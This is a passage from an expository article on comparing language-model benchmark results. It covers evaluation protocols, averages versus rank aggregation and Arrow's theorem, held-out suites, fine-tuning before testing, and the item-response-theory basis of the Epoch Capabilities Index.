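These choices can matter more than the differences between training sets. Wang and colleagues' full results include both versions of several benchmarks. The 65B Tülu model solves 29.2% of HumanEval problems in one try and 49.4% at least once in ten tries. On BBH, ChatGPT scores 49.0 without chain of thought and 66.1 with it, while GPT-4 scores 50.9 and 88.0. The gap between the two models is about 2 points without chain of thought, which is how Yang and colleagues run BBH, and about 22 points with it, which is how Ivison and colleagues do.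 Skipping chain of thought saves computing time but can hide most of the difference between two models.

### Which averages can be set side by side

The averages of Pang and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues can be compared, at least for Llama-3.1-8B. The papers use the same five benchmarks and share two authors, Jinlong Pang and Jiaheng Wei. The best evidence is the untuned model's scores, which should match in any two papers with the same protocol. The model averages 46.6 in one paper and 46.5 in the other, and no benchmark differs by more than 1.5 points. Pang and colleagues label their TruthfulQA metric "exact match", but the untuned model scores 33.5 in their paper and 32.9 in the later one, so both probably used the product of the two rates.

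| Llama-3.1-8B tuned on | Pang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untuned) | 46.6 | 46.5 |
| Full pool of about 300,000 examples | 57.7 | 56.8 |
| Random selection | 57.4 | 54.7 |
| Longest examples | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| LESS | 58.0 | 56.8 |
| DS2 | 61.4 | 55.8 |

The last four rows have the same labels but different training sets. Pang and colleagues chose 10,000 examples from the whole pool, whereas Yang and colleagues chose 54,888 from the 123,786 with low ratings. Each score is a fair measurement of its model, but the 5.6-point difference between the two DS2 scores comes from the data the method could choose from.

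Neither paper reports that DS2 with access to the whole pool averaged higher on Llama than Yang and colleagues' rewritten examples. DS2 averaged between 60.2 and 61.4, depending on which language model did the rating, while the rewritten examples averaged 57.4, the highest in Yang and colleagues' table for Llama. The low-rated pool is the right one for Yang and colleagues' question, which was how much they could recover from examples that other methods discard. The higher figure is more relevant to someone who wants the best training set. For Mistral-7B-v0.3 the two methods score about the same, at 52.0 for DS2 and 52.2 for the rewritten set.

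Averages from papers with different suites can mislead readers, even when the papers share a base model and some of their authors. Wang and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on the first Tülu mixture and got an average of 45.7. Ivison and colleagues report an average of 49.5 for Llama 2 7B tuned on its successor, the Tülu 2 mixture. The second average is 3.8 points higher only because it includes SQuAD, a reading test on which the model scores 86.9. Over the six benchmarks that both papers use, the newer model averages 43.2, which is 2.5 points worse than the older one.

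Even that corrected comparison is unreliable. Much of the deficit comes from GSM8K, where the scores are 37.0 on 200 questions and 22.7 on all 1,319. The 14-point gap is about four times the standard error of the smaller test, so the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain it. A reader can't tell from the averages whether the cause is the training data or some other difference in the set-up.

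Scores are easier to compare across papers when a paper reports more than one setting. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) gives MMLU scores with no examples and with five, and BBH scores with and without chain of thought, along with standard deviations over three runs. Readers can compare whichever scores match another paper's protocol.

### One row, several models

Some rows in these tables average the scores of several specialist models, so they don't describe any single model. In one experiment, Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 examples for each of their seven benchmarks, trained a separate model on each set, and tested each model only on the benchmark its data was selected for. Their method, RDS+, compares the model's internal representation of each candidate example with its representations of sample questions, then keeps the closest matches. With the largest pool, the seven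 RDS+ models average 50.5. In a second experiment, a single model trained on 326,000 examples averages 50.9 over the same seven benchmarks.

Yang and colleagues' table mixes the two kinds of row. For LESS and RDS+, they selected a different training set for each benchmark, so those rows average the scores of several models. For the rewritten set, they trained a single model for all five benchmarks. This difference would normally favour LESS and RDS+. Another row, "RDS+ (Best)", takes the highest score on each benchmark from any of the RDS+ models, which raises the average on Llama from 50.8 to 55.4. Nearly half of the increase comes from TyDiQA, where the model trained on data selected for TyDiQA scores 42.0 and a model trained on data selected for another benchmark scores 53.0. Picking the best result after seeing the test scores also benefits from luck, so this row probably overstates what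 RDS+ could achieve.

An average can also hide where a gain comes from. Tuning Llama on the rewritten set raises its average from 46.5 to 57.4, and about three quarters of that gain comes from TyDiQA, where the untuned model scores only 22.1. The same set raises Mistral's average by 6.1 points, mostly through TruthfulQA. TyDiQA contributes almost nothing to Mistral's gain because the untuned model already scores 54.8 on it.

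TyDiQA also explains why selecting the longest examples looks so different in the two papers. The model trained on those examples scores 23.0 on TyDiQA in Pang and colleagues' results, no better than the untuned model, and 61.2 in Yang and colleagues' results. Without TyDiQA, the method's averages are 57.2 and 56.0, so its average in the earlier paper goes from 6.6 points below the later paper's to slightly above it.

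### Development suites and held-out suites

Some methods select training data for particular benchmarks, so the data can come to fit the suite. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* uses each benchmark's solved examples twice, first to choose training data that resembles them and then as the examples in the test prompt. RDS+ also takes its sample questions from the benchmarks, but not from the test questions.

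Choosing one training set for several benchmarks by similarity raises the same problem as averaging their scores, because similarity scores run higher for some benchmarks than for others. Ivison and colleagues found that training examples resembled GSM8K questions more closely than they resembled AlpacaEval requests. When they averaged the similarity scores over benchmarks, GSM8K had the most influence on which examples were selected. Selecting examples for each benchmark in turn raised the final model's average from 47.9 to 50.9.

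To see how much RDS+ depends on examples from the test suite, they also ran it with sample questions from elsewhere. Arena Hard is a set of difficult requests from users of a chatbot comparison site, and WildChat is a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The table gives the lead over a random selection that draws evenly from all data sources, in points of the seven-benchmark average:

| Source of the sample questions | Llama 2 7B, 326,000 examples | Llama 3.1 8B, 939,000 examples |
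|---|---|---|
| The seven benchmarks | +3.4 | +1.4 |
| Arena Hard | +2.9 | −7.4 |
| WildChat | +0.3 | – |

Ivison and colleagues conclude from the Llama 2 results that selecting training data with questions from outside the suite can work nearly as well as using the benchmarks' own questions. The Llama 3.1 results suggest otherwise. Selecting with Arena Hard gives the highest AlpacaEval score in the table, 84.5, but the TyDiQA and SQuAD scores are each more than 20 points lower than with the benchmarks' own questions. Both tests use F1, which penalises long answers, and data chosen to resemble difficult chat requests may well teach a model to write at length.

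Developers of open models now often guard against this by keeping some benchmarks out of their decisions. *OPT-IML* already used separate tasks for choosing settings and for testing. The 2024 Tülu 3 report divides its benchmarks into a development suite, which guided the work, and an unseen suite, which the team did not use until the end. The *Olmo 3* team does much the same for base models.

A held-out average still needs careful reading. A model usually has different averages on the two suites simply because one is harder, so a drop from 60 to 45 doesn't show that its developers tuned it to the development suite. What matters is whether its lead over another model shrinks. If $D$ is the development suite, $H$ the held-out suite, $A$ the new model and $B$ a model whose developers used neither suite, the quantity to look at is

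$$\big[C_D(A) - C_D(B)\big] - \big[C_H(A) - C_H(B)\big]$$

A large positive value suggests that some of A's lead is specific to the development suite. It could also mean that A is better at skills that only $D$ tests, so the two suites should cover similar skills with different questions.

Some development averages are more elaborate, such as Reflection AI's category average of rescaled scores for Beam, but a plain mean is still common. *Instella* (2025), the report on a fully open three-billion-parameter model, averages nine benchmarks: MMLU, TruthfulQA, BBH, GPQA, GSM8K, MATH, IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, in which a judge model scores conversations out of ten. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses five of these, along with ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and three long-document tasks.

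An average over nine benchmarks leaves room for selective reporting. The *Instella* report gives the tuned model an average lead of 5.83 points over Gemma-2-2B and lists gains on six benchmarks, which add up to 64.9 points. If the average is a plain mean of all nine, the differences should add up to only 52.5 points, so Instella must trail Gemma by a total of about 12 points on the other three. These are TruthfulQA and the two tests closest to how people use a chat model, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench.

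An average may not measure safety at all. Ivison and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B tuned on data chosen by RDS+ averages 76.1 on seven benchmarks, against 73.3 for the official Tülu 3 model at the same stage of training. About 12% of the official training mixture consists of examples that teach a model to handle harmful requests or to decline requests it shouldn't fulfil, but none of the benchmarks tests either skill. A method that selects data for those benchmarks would not favor such examples, and if it dropped them all, the average would not reflect the loss.

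## Ranking models instead of averaging their scores

Composite scores for instruction-tuned models often add accuracies, F1 scores and win rates as if a point meant the same thing in each. Ranking methods avoid this problem because they use only the order of the models on each test, so a test can report a percentage, a mark out of ten or a count of errors.

### Four ways to rank three models

Suppose three models take three tests with different units (the scores are invented):

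| Model | Exam accuracy (%) | Conversation mark (out of 10) | Translation errors per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 7.1 | 14 |
| B | 60 | 7.4 | 13 |
| C | 75 | 6.0 | 20 |

The mean of A's three numbers is 27.7, which measures nothing, since a high number is good on the first two tests and bad on the third. The ranks are easy to combine:

| Model | Places | Mean rank | Borda points | Pairwise win rate | Models it beats on most tests |
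|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 of 6 | C |
| B | 3, 1, 1 | 1.67 | 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 of 6 | A and C |
| C | 1, 3, 3 | 2.33 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 2 of 6 | None |

Mean rank is a model's average place across the tests, so lower is better. On each test, the Borda count gives a model one point for every model ranked below it. The pairwise win rate is the share of comparisons a model wins when it is compared with each of the others on each test. Stanford's HELM originally ranked models by pairwise win rate over 16 core sets of tests, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023). A Condorcet winner beats each of the other models on a majority of the tests. Here B is the Condorcet winner because it beats A on two of the three tests and also beats C on two.

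Without ties, the first three methods always give the same order. A model in place $r$ among $m$ models beats $m - r$ of them, which is also its number of Borda points on that test. If $w$ is its win rate over all tests, then

$$\text{mean rank} = m - (m-1)\,w$$

For B, this gives $3 - 2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 1.67$. A Condorcet winner is a different idea, and some sets of scores don't have one.

All four methods discard the size of the gaps between scores. C leads the exam by 13 points and B beats A on the conversation test by only 0.3 of a mark, but each counts as one win. C's exam score could fall to 63 or rise to 100 without changing the second table. *InstructEval* (2023) criticises HELM's win rates for this reason. A gap well within sampling error also counts as a full win.

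*Encoder vs Decoder* (2024) proposes a compromise called the mean rank score. On each data set, the method sorts the models and works down the list. Where two models differ significantly, it measures the gap between them in standard deviations of all the models' scores. This reduces the effect of noise while still counting large gaps, but adding a model changes the standard deviation, which slightly shifts the other models' scores.

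Some recent papers report both kinds of summary. *When Agents Fail* (October 2026) tests AI agents on six benchmarks and reports win rates alongside the raw scores. Four of the benchmarks mark each task as a success or a failure, and two give partial credit. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) combines its results by score and by rank. In both summaries, EngGPT2-16B-A3B is above four other Italian models and below GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-8B.

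Ranking and averaging can also disagree sharply. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) applied several voting rules to GLUE, an older suite of English language tasks with a human baseline. Under the rule that counts only first places, the human baseline rose 13 places, to second, because people had the best score on several tasks. Researchers who had concluded from the average that models had overtaken people on GLUE might have been less sure after seeing this ranking.

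### How a weak model can change the leader

Suppose A and B take five tests. A wins the first three easily, and B wins the last two narrowly. Then someone adds a weak model, C:

| Model | Each of tests 1 to 3 | Each of tests 4 and 5 | Mean score | Wins, A and B only | Wins with C added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 68.0 | 3 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| B | 70 | 52 | 62.8 | 2 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| C | 30 | 51 | 38.4 | – | 2 of 10 |

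C finishes between B and A on the last two tests. B therefore beats C on all five tests and A beats C on only three, which puts B first on win rate, Borda points and mean rank, even though neither A's nor B's answers have changed. A is still the Condorcet winner, because it beats each of the others on three of the five tests, and it still has the highest mean score.

Rofin and colleagues measured how often adding systems to a ranking changes the order of two systems already in it. They used GLUE, which had 30 systems, and started with two chosen at random, then added the others one at a time. The order of the first two changed about eight times on average under the Borda count. It changed about three times under the Copeland rule, which scores each system by the number of systems it beats on most tasks minus the number that beat it. It never changed under the plain average.

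The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no way of combining voters' rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply his theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. The conditions then become:

- No single task decides the order of every pair of models whatever the other tasks show.
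- If every task puts A above B, the final ranking does too.
- The order of A and B in the final ranking depends only on how the tasks order A and B, so other models make no difference.
- The method works for any combination of task rankings, with at least three tasks and three models.

No method that produces a final ranking from task rankings alone can meet all four conditions. Win rates break the third, as the table shows. Majority comparisons between pairs of models meet it, but they may not produce a ranking, because A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A.

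A plain average avoids the theorem because it uses the sizes of the gaps as well as the order, but it assumes that a point on one benchmark is worth as much as a point on another. Averages of min-max or z-scores do not avoid the theorem, because those scales depend on which models are in the comparison.

HELM's developers have used both win rates and mean scores. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the 2022 paper that introduced the project, they wrote that they did not believe any single method of aggregation could suit every purpose. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026), HELM first chose win rates because its tests used different metrics. In 2025 HELM switched to mean scores for its HELM Capabilities leaderboard because win rates depend on which models are compared and are sensitive to small changes in scores. Stanford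 CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) also reports mean scores.

Win rates do have an advantage when developers may have trained on the test questions. Gordienko and colleagues took each model in turn and calculated how many tasks its developer would have to include in training to put it first, assuming a perfect score on each of those tasks and no change on the others. For the median model:

| Suite | Plain average | Majority comparisons | Win rate |
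|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | 16 | 29 | 44.5 |
| BBH (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | 13 | 12 | 22 |

Raising a score from 30 to 100 on one MMLU subject adds more than a point to a model's average, enough to pass several other models. When models are ranked by win rate, the most a model can gain on a subject is first place. This makes cheating harder, but an honest breakthrough on a few tasks also adds little to a model's win rate.

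### Diverse suites give less stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt also measured how much rankings change in practice. They define diversity as how much the order of the models differs between the tasks in a suite. It is 0 if the order is the same on every task and close to 1 if the rankings look random. They define sensitivity as how far the final ranking can move after a change that should not matter.

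For suites that average scores, the change is to replace some of the correct answers with random ones. If a share $\alpha_j$ of task $j$'s answers stays intact, model $i$'s score $s_{ij}$ becomes

$$\alpha_j s_{ij} + (1 - \alpha_j)\,p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the score on questions with random answers. The second term is the same for every model, so it has no effect on the ranking. The first multiplies the task's weight by $\alpha_j$. Sensitivity therefore measures how far the least favourable choice of weights can change the order, and the search allowed some tasks to lose up to 99% of their weight or more.

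Among the top 100 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82, new weights reversed the order of 54% of model pairs. On GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE, with diversities of 0.16 and 0.13, they reversed 11% and 12%. Across the suites that average scores, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96.

For eleven suites that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and searched for a set of lower-ranked models that would change the order of that top fifth the most. In more than half of the suites, at least one leading model moved by half the length of the list or more. The correlation with diversity was weaker, at 0.61, perhaps partly because they had to fill in missing scores.

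Part of this trade-off is unavoidable. If all the tasks in a suite rank the models the same way, changing the weights can't change the ranking, but the suite is little more informative than one of its tasks. Combining arithmetic, code and truthfulness covers more, but the order of more pairs of models then depends on the weights. The measured changes are worst cases found by search, so they don't show how often an ordinary choice of weights would change a leaderboard.

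### When majority comparisons give a consistent ranking

Arrow's fourth condition requires a method to cope with any combination of rankings, but real benchmarks may never produce the awkward ones. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for conditions under which majority comparisons always work. In their study the voters are different metrics on the same data set, such as accuracy and speed. Their example of a failure comes from HELM's results on the formal logic questions in MMLU:

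| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
| Time (seconds) | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Answer length (bytes) | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. The Borda count doesn't break the cycle, because every model has a mean rank of 2. Cycles like this appeared in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects.

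The best known of their conditions is single-peakedness. It holds if the models fit on a line such that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. On the questions about human ageing, the line runs from GPT-4-1106 through GPT-4-0613 to GPT-3.5. Accuracy ranks GPT-4-1106 first, answer length GPT-4-0613 and speed GPT-3.5. When the condition holds and the number of metrics is odd, majority comparisons always give a consistent ranking that meets Arrow's other conditions. Here GPT-4-0613 comes first because it beats each of the others on two metrics.

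Two other conditions guarantee this. The first is that any set of models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks every model in one group above every model in the other. The second is that any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

Gordienko and colleagues checked the conditions on 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, mostly with three to five models each:

| Metrics in the combination | Single-peaked on all 57 subjects |
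|---|---|
| Accuracy metrics only | 99.0% |
| At least one efficiency metric | 33.1% |
| All combinations | 40.9% |

The 99% figure is less impressive than it looks because the four accuracy metrics are nearly the same, differing in how much extra text they allow around the answer. The conditions are also stricter than necessary for a consistent ranking. Majority comparisons gave a consistent ranking in 94% of individual cases, against 67% for random rankings. On OpenML, a collection of general machine-learning data sets, only four of 80 data sets met any of the conditions, but 40 gave a consistent ranking. On another 21, one model beat all the others even though the full ranking contained a cycle.

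These results don't settle what happens when the voters are tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* found a Condorcet winner on both MMLU and BBH, but the tasks within each of these are more alike than those in a typical mixed suite. On SuperGLUE, Rofin and colleagues found no Condorcet winner among 22 systems when every task had the same weight, though ten of the systems could each win under some other weighting. T5, for example, wins if two reading tasks each get half the weight and the rest get none. Ranking avoids combining scores in different units, but someone still has to decide how much each task matters.

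### Rankings with missing scores

Majority comparisons can also work when some scores are missing. Rofin and colleagues compare two systems only on tasks for which both have a score. To test this, they deleted scores at random from complete leaderboards, ranked the systems again and compared the top seven with the original order. For the plain average, they filled each gap with a median value. The Copeland rule stayed closest to the original order on GLUE and SuperGLUE. On VALUE, a suite of video tasks with only seven models, it did about as well as the average.

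Filling in a missing score with the median is crude, since it gives strong and weak models much the same score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method, which predicts a missing score from the model's other results, would be a stronger baseline to compare with the Copeland rule.

Missing scores in real benchmarks are also rarely random. Humans have scores on only six of VALUE's 11 tasks, yet the majority rules name them the overall winner. The data don't show whether humans would have won on the other five. When missing scores leave three models in a cycle, the Copeland rule gives each of them a score of 0.

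### Rankings after the same fine-tuning

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, suggest that benchmarks rank models differently in large part because some models saw more text resembling a given benchmark during training. A model's score therefore reflects this exposure as well as its ability.

They tested 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters, on 24 benchmarks. First they ran every model as it was, with zero-shot prompts. Then they fine-tuned each model on a benchmark's own training examples, with the same procedure for all, and tested it on that benchmark's test questions. This took 1,464 tuned models, one for each pair of model and benchmark. To compare the two approaches, they calculated Kendall's τ for every pair of benchmarks:

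| Pairs of benchmarks | τ, models as they were | τ, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All 276 pairs | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Within mathematics | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Within question answering | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Within language understanding | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Question answering against language understanding | 0.37 | 0.76 |

A τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks order 24% of the pairs of models differently. After fine-tuning, this fell to 12%, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Before fine-tuning, even the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, disagreed about more than a fifth of the pairs of models, so similar tests can still rank models differently.

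Preparation may not fully explain the improvement. Zero-shot prompts put base models at a disadvantage, so few-shot prompts might have achieved part of it without any training. The team also dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning had odd results, such as failing to help more than a fifth of the models, and dropping them probably increased agreement.

One result suggests that the tuned rankings reflect real differences between models. Ranking base models by how well they predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning gave much the same order as the benchmarks did afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.51.

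All this seems to conflict with Zeng and Papailiopoulos's evidence that benchmark scores are strongly correlated. In the fine-tuning study, too, a single factor accounts for 70% of the variation before fine-tuning and 86% afterwards.

Benchmarks can share one dominant factor and still order about a quarter of model pairs differently. If scores follow a normal distribution, a τ of 0.52 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of $\sin(\pi \times 0.52/2) \approx 0.73$. If 24 benchmarks all correlated with each other at this level, one factor would account for about $(1 + 23 \times 0.73)/24 \approx 74\%$ of the variation, close to the 70% observed.

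These pairs are mostly models of similar strength. The 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the largest will score above the smallest on almost any test. An average over one suite is therefore a reasonable guide to broad differences on another, but a poor one to the order of close rivals, such as Yang and colleagues' versions of Mistral-7B, where a different version led on each of five benchmarks.

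Fine-tuning every model before testing it would make the choice of suite matter less, but the scores would then measure a model's potential, and someone who wants to use a model as it is needs the ordinary scores. Many commercial developers also don't easily allow customers to fine-tune their models, and many newer benchmarks have no training examples.

Even if different suites ranked models more similarly, their average scores would still not be comparable. If every model scored 20 points higher on one suite than on another, both suites would rank the models identically, and the rankings would not show the difference in difficulty.

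## Placing different tests on one scale

Item response theory estimates test difficulty and test-taker ability together from one table of scores. It comes from educational testing, where students who sat different exam papers need comparable marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) used a simple form of it to put language models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. Epoch AI now maintains that scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers 264 models.

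### How one model links two tests

The method gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$p_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. Solving for capability gives

$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{p_{m,b}}{1 - p_{m,b}}$$

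Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1. Model A has taken only the first test and model B only the second, but a third model, L, has taken both:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L | 62% | 38% |
| A | 50% | – |
| B | – | 30% |

For L, the logarithm in the formula is 0.49 on test 1 and −0.49 on test 2. L is therefore 4.9 points above test 1's difficulty and 4.9 points below test 2's, so test 2 is about ten points harder. If test 1 has a difficulty of 140, test 2 has a difficulty of about 150.

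Model A scored 50% on test 1, so its capability is 140. Model B's capability is $150 + 10\ln(0.3/0.7) = 141.5$. B is slightly better, although its raw score is 20 points lower. On these estimates, A would score 27% on test 2, where B scored 30%, and B would score 54% on test 1, where A scored 50%. Without L, or a chain of other models connecting the two tests, A's and B's scores could not be compared.

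A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which consists of machine-learning problems with unusual data, and ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
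| Capability needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 points | About 13 points |

ARC-AGI sharply separates models whose ability is near its difficulty but is of little use for models far above or below it. WeirdML separates models less sharply, but over a wider range of ability.

### From a table of scores to an index

Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values.

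The scores alone do not determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves every expected score the same, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The team therefore gave WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has 2.65.

Epoch AI's current index uses the same formula but a different fit. Its software draws thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are all plausible given the scores. It then rescales each draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. If $c$ is a capability before rescaling,

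$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20 \cdot \frac{c_m - c_{\text{Sonnet}}}{c_{\text{GPT-5}} - c_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

The published figure is a model's mean over the draws, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The two anchor models have no interval because they get the same value in every draw. Uncertainty about the distance between them is included in the other models' intervals. If the true distance were 10% shorter than estimated, a model scored 20 points above GPT-5 should be about 22 points above it.

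The fit also allows each benchmark its own amount of noise, $\sigma_b$. The standard deviation of scores around the expected score $p$ is $2\sigma_b\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest at 50%. Near the ends of the scale the noise in the score shrinks, but capability becomes harder to estimate, because a large change in capability then produces only a tiny change in score. For a slope of 0.1 and a noise level of 0.1, the middle of Epoch AI's starting assumptions, the rough figures are:

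| Score | Distance above the test's difficulty | Value of the last percentage point | Standard error of capability from this one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 70% | 8.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 22 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| 99% | 46 | 7.0 | 20 |

This is presumably why Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after rescaling for chance, are between 10% and 90%. The rule replaced a looser one that required four scores of any size. Models that qualify keep all their scores, including those near 0% or 100%.

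By the same arithmetic, one score per model is weak evidence of a difference between A and B. They are 1.5 points apart, and the standard error of that gap is about 6 points. Four scores near 50% would reduce a model's own standard error to about 2 points if the errors are independent, but its 90% interval would still be more than six points wide.

The fit weights the benchmarks implicitly. Near the middle of the scale, a benchmark's influence on a model's estimated capability is roughly proportional to $\alpha_b^2/\sigma_b^2$. If their noise were equal, ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much as WeirdML for a model of capability 145, whereas a plain average would weight them equally.

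### One number for ability

All the slopes are positive, so the fit predicts that the model with the higher capability will score higher on every benchmark, and it treats any exception as noise. Exceptions are common. In the fine-tuning study by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, two benchmarks typically ranked about a quarter of model pairs differently before tuning.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot capture everything a model can do, and chose it for simplicity. It works fairly well. The expected scores accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These scores were used in the fit, so matching them is a weaker test than predicting new ones.

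The errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, in which models work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI analyzed nearly the same data and found two main components in the scores. The first is close to general capability. The second, which it named "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

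Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) confirmed the coding and mathematics parts using a separate index for each subject. In most generations, Claude models have scored higher on the software index than on the general one. The mathematics gap may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within a point of their general scores.

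This matters most when scores are missing. If every test has the same slope and noise, a model with a capability of 150 in coding and 130 in vision gets about 140 when tested equally on both, but 150 when tested only on coding. Its interval would not reveal that the vision results were missing. Developers choose which results to publish, and 14 of the index's 59 benchmarks rely on scores that developers report themselves.

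A multidimensional model gives each test-taker several abilities and each benchmark a weight for every ability:

$$p_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\sum_k a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} \,-\, d_b\right)}}$$

Here $\theta_{mk}$ is the strength of model $m$ in skill $k$, $a_{bk}$ is how much benchmark $b$ depends on that skill, and $d_b$ sets the benchmark's difficulty. Outside researchers extended the ECI in this way in 2026, using four skills. They did so because people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and badly on hard science questions, while many models do the reverse, and no single scale can produce both orders of difficulty.

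The four skills were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, long tasks carried out as an agent, and older question-answering tests. The four-skill version predicted left-out scores much better than the one-skill version. But only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated fits found different sets of skills until the researchers assumed that human experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything and that newer models in a family tend to be better. There is therefore good evidence for more than one skill, but the particular four depend partly on those assumptions.

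One number is also not enough to summarize a model's safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use individual questions, as item response theory normally does, whereas the ECI uses one average per benchmark. Ho and colleagues point out that under their approach, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. The ECI's current list has both versions of ARC-AGI and of OSWorld, a test of computer use, and merging either pair would change the weights. Question-level results would avoid this problem,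 but many benchmarks don't publish them. Such results also make testing cheaper. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions, each chosen based on earlier answers, were enough to estimate a model's score on several of the safety benchmarks, which cuts the cost by 97 to 99%.

### Weak links and unequal protocols

Most of the old benchmarks in the ECI, such as MMLU and GSM8K, have scores mainly for older models, and the newest have scores mainly for recent ones. The gap in ECI score between a 2023 model and a 2026 model therefore depends on the models in between that were tested on both old and new benchmarks.

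The number of linking models limits precision. If each has one score on each side, with a standard error of 4 points per score, a single linking model gives the offset between two groups of tests with an error of $4\sqrt{2} \approx 5.7$ points. Two linking models reduce this to 4 points and sixteen to 1.4. The error shifts every model on one side by the same amount, so testing more models within either group doesn't reduce it. Ho and colleagues describe a related problem at the top of the scale. Models mostly fail the newest benchmarks, so those scores lie on the flat part of the curve, and the fit probably overestimates how hard the tests are.

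Anthropic uses its own version of the index to check whether progress is speeding up. Anthropic (2026) included it in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document on the model's abilities and risks. The day after publication, the company reworded that section to distinguish its "internal fork" from the public leaderboard. According to a summary of the method, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own, and few results link them to Epoch AI's public data, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* adds that Anthropic published its scores only as a plot, so the values it uses were read off that plot. Outsiders cannot check the fit because it depends on private tests.

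The formula also assumes that a score on a benchmark means the same thing for every model. Epoch AI runs 13 of its 59 benchmarks itself, consistently across models. The other scores come from outside leaderboards and developers, who may use different prompts and software for different models. If a change of software raises a model's score from 50% to 60% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that benchmark alone places the model four points higher on the common scale. Epoch AI plans future work on making scores comparable "in an apples-to-apples way."

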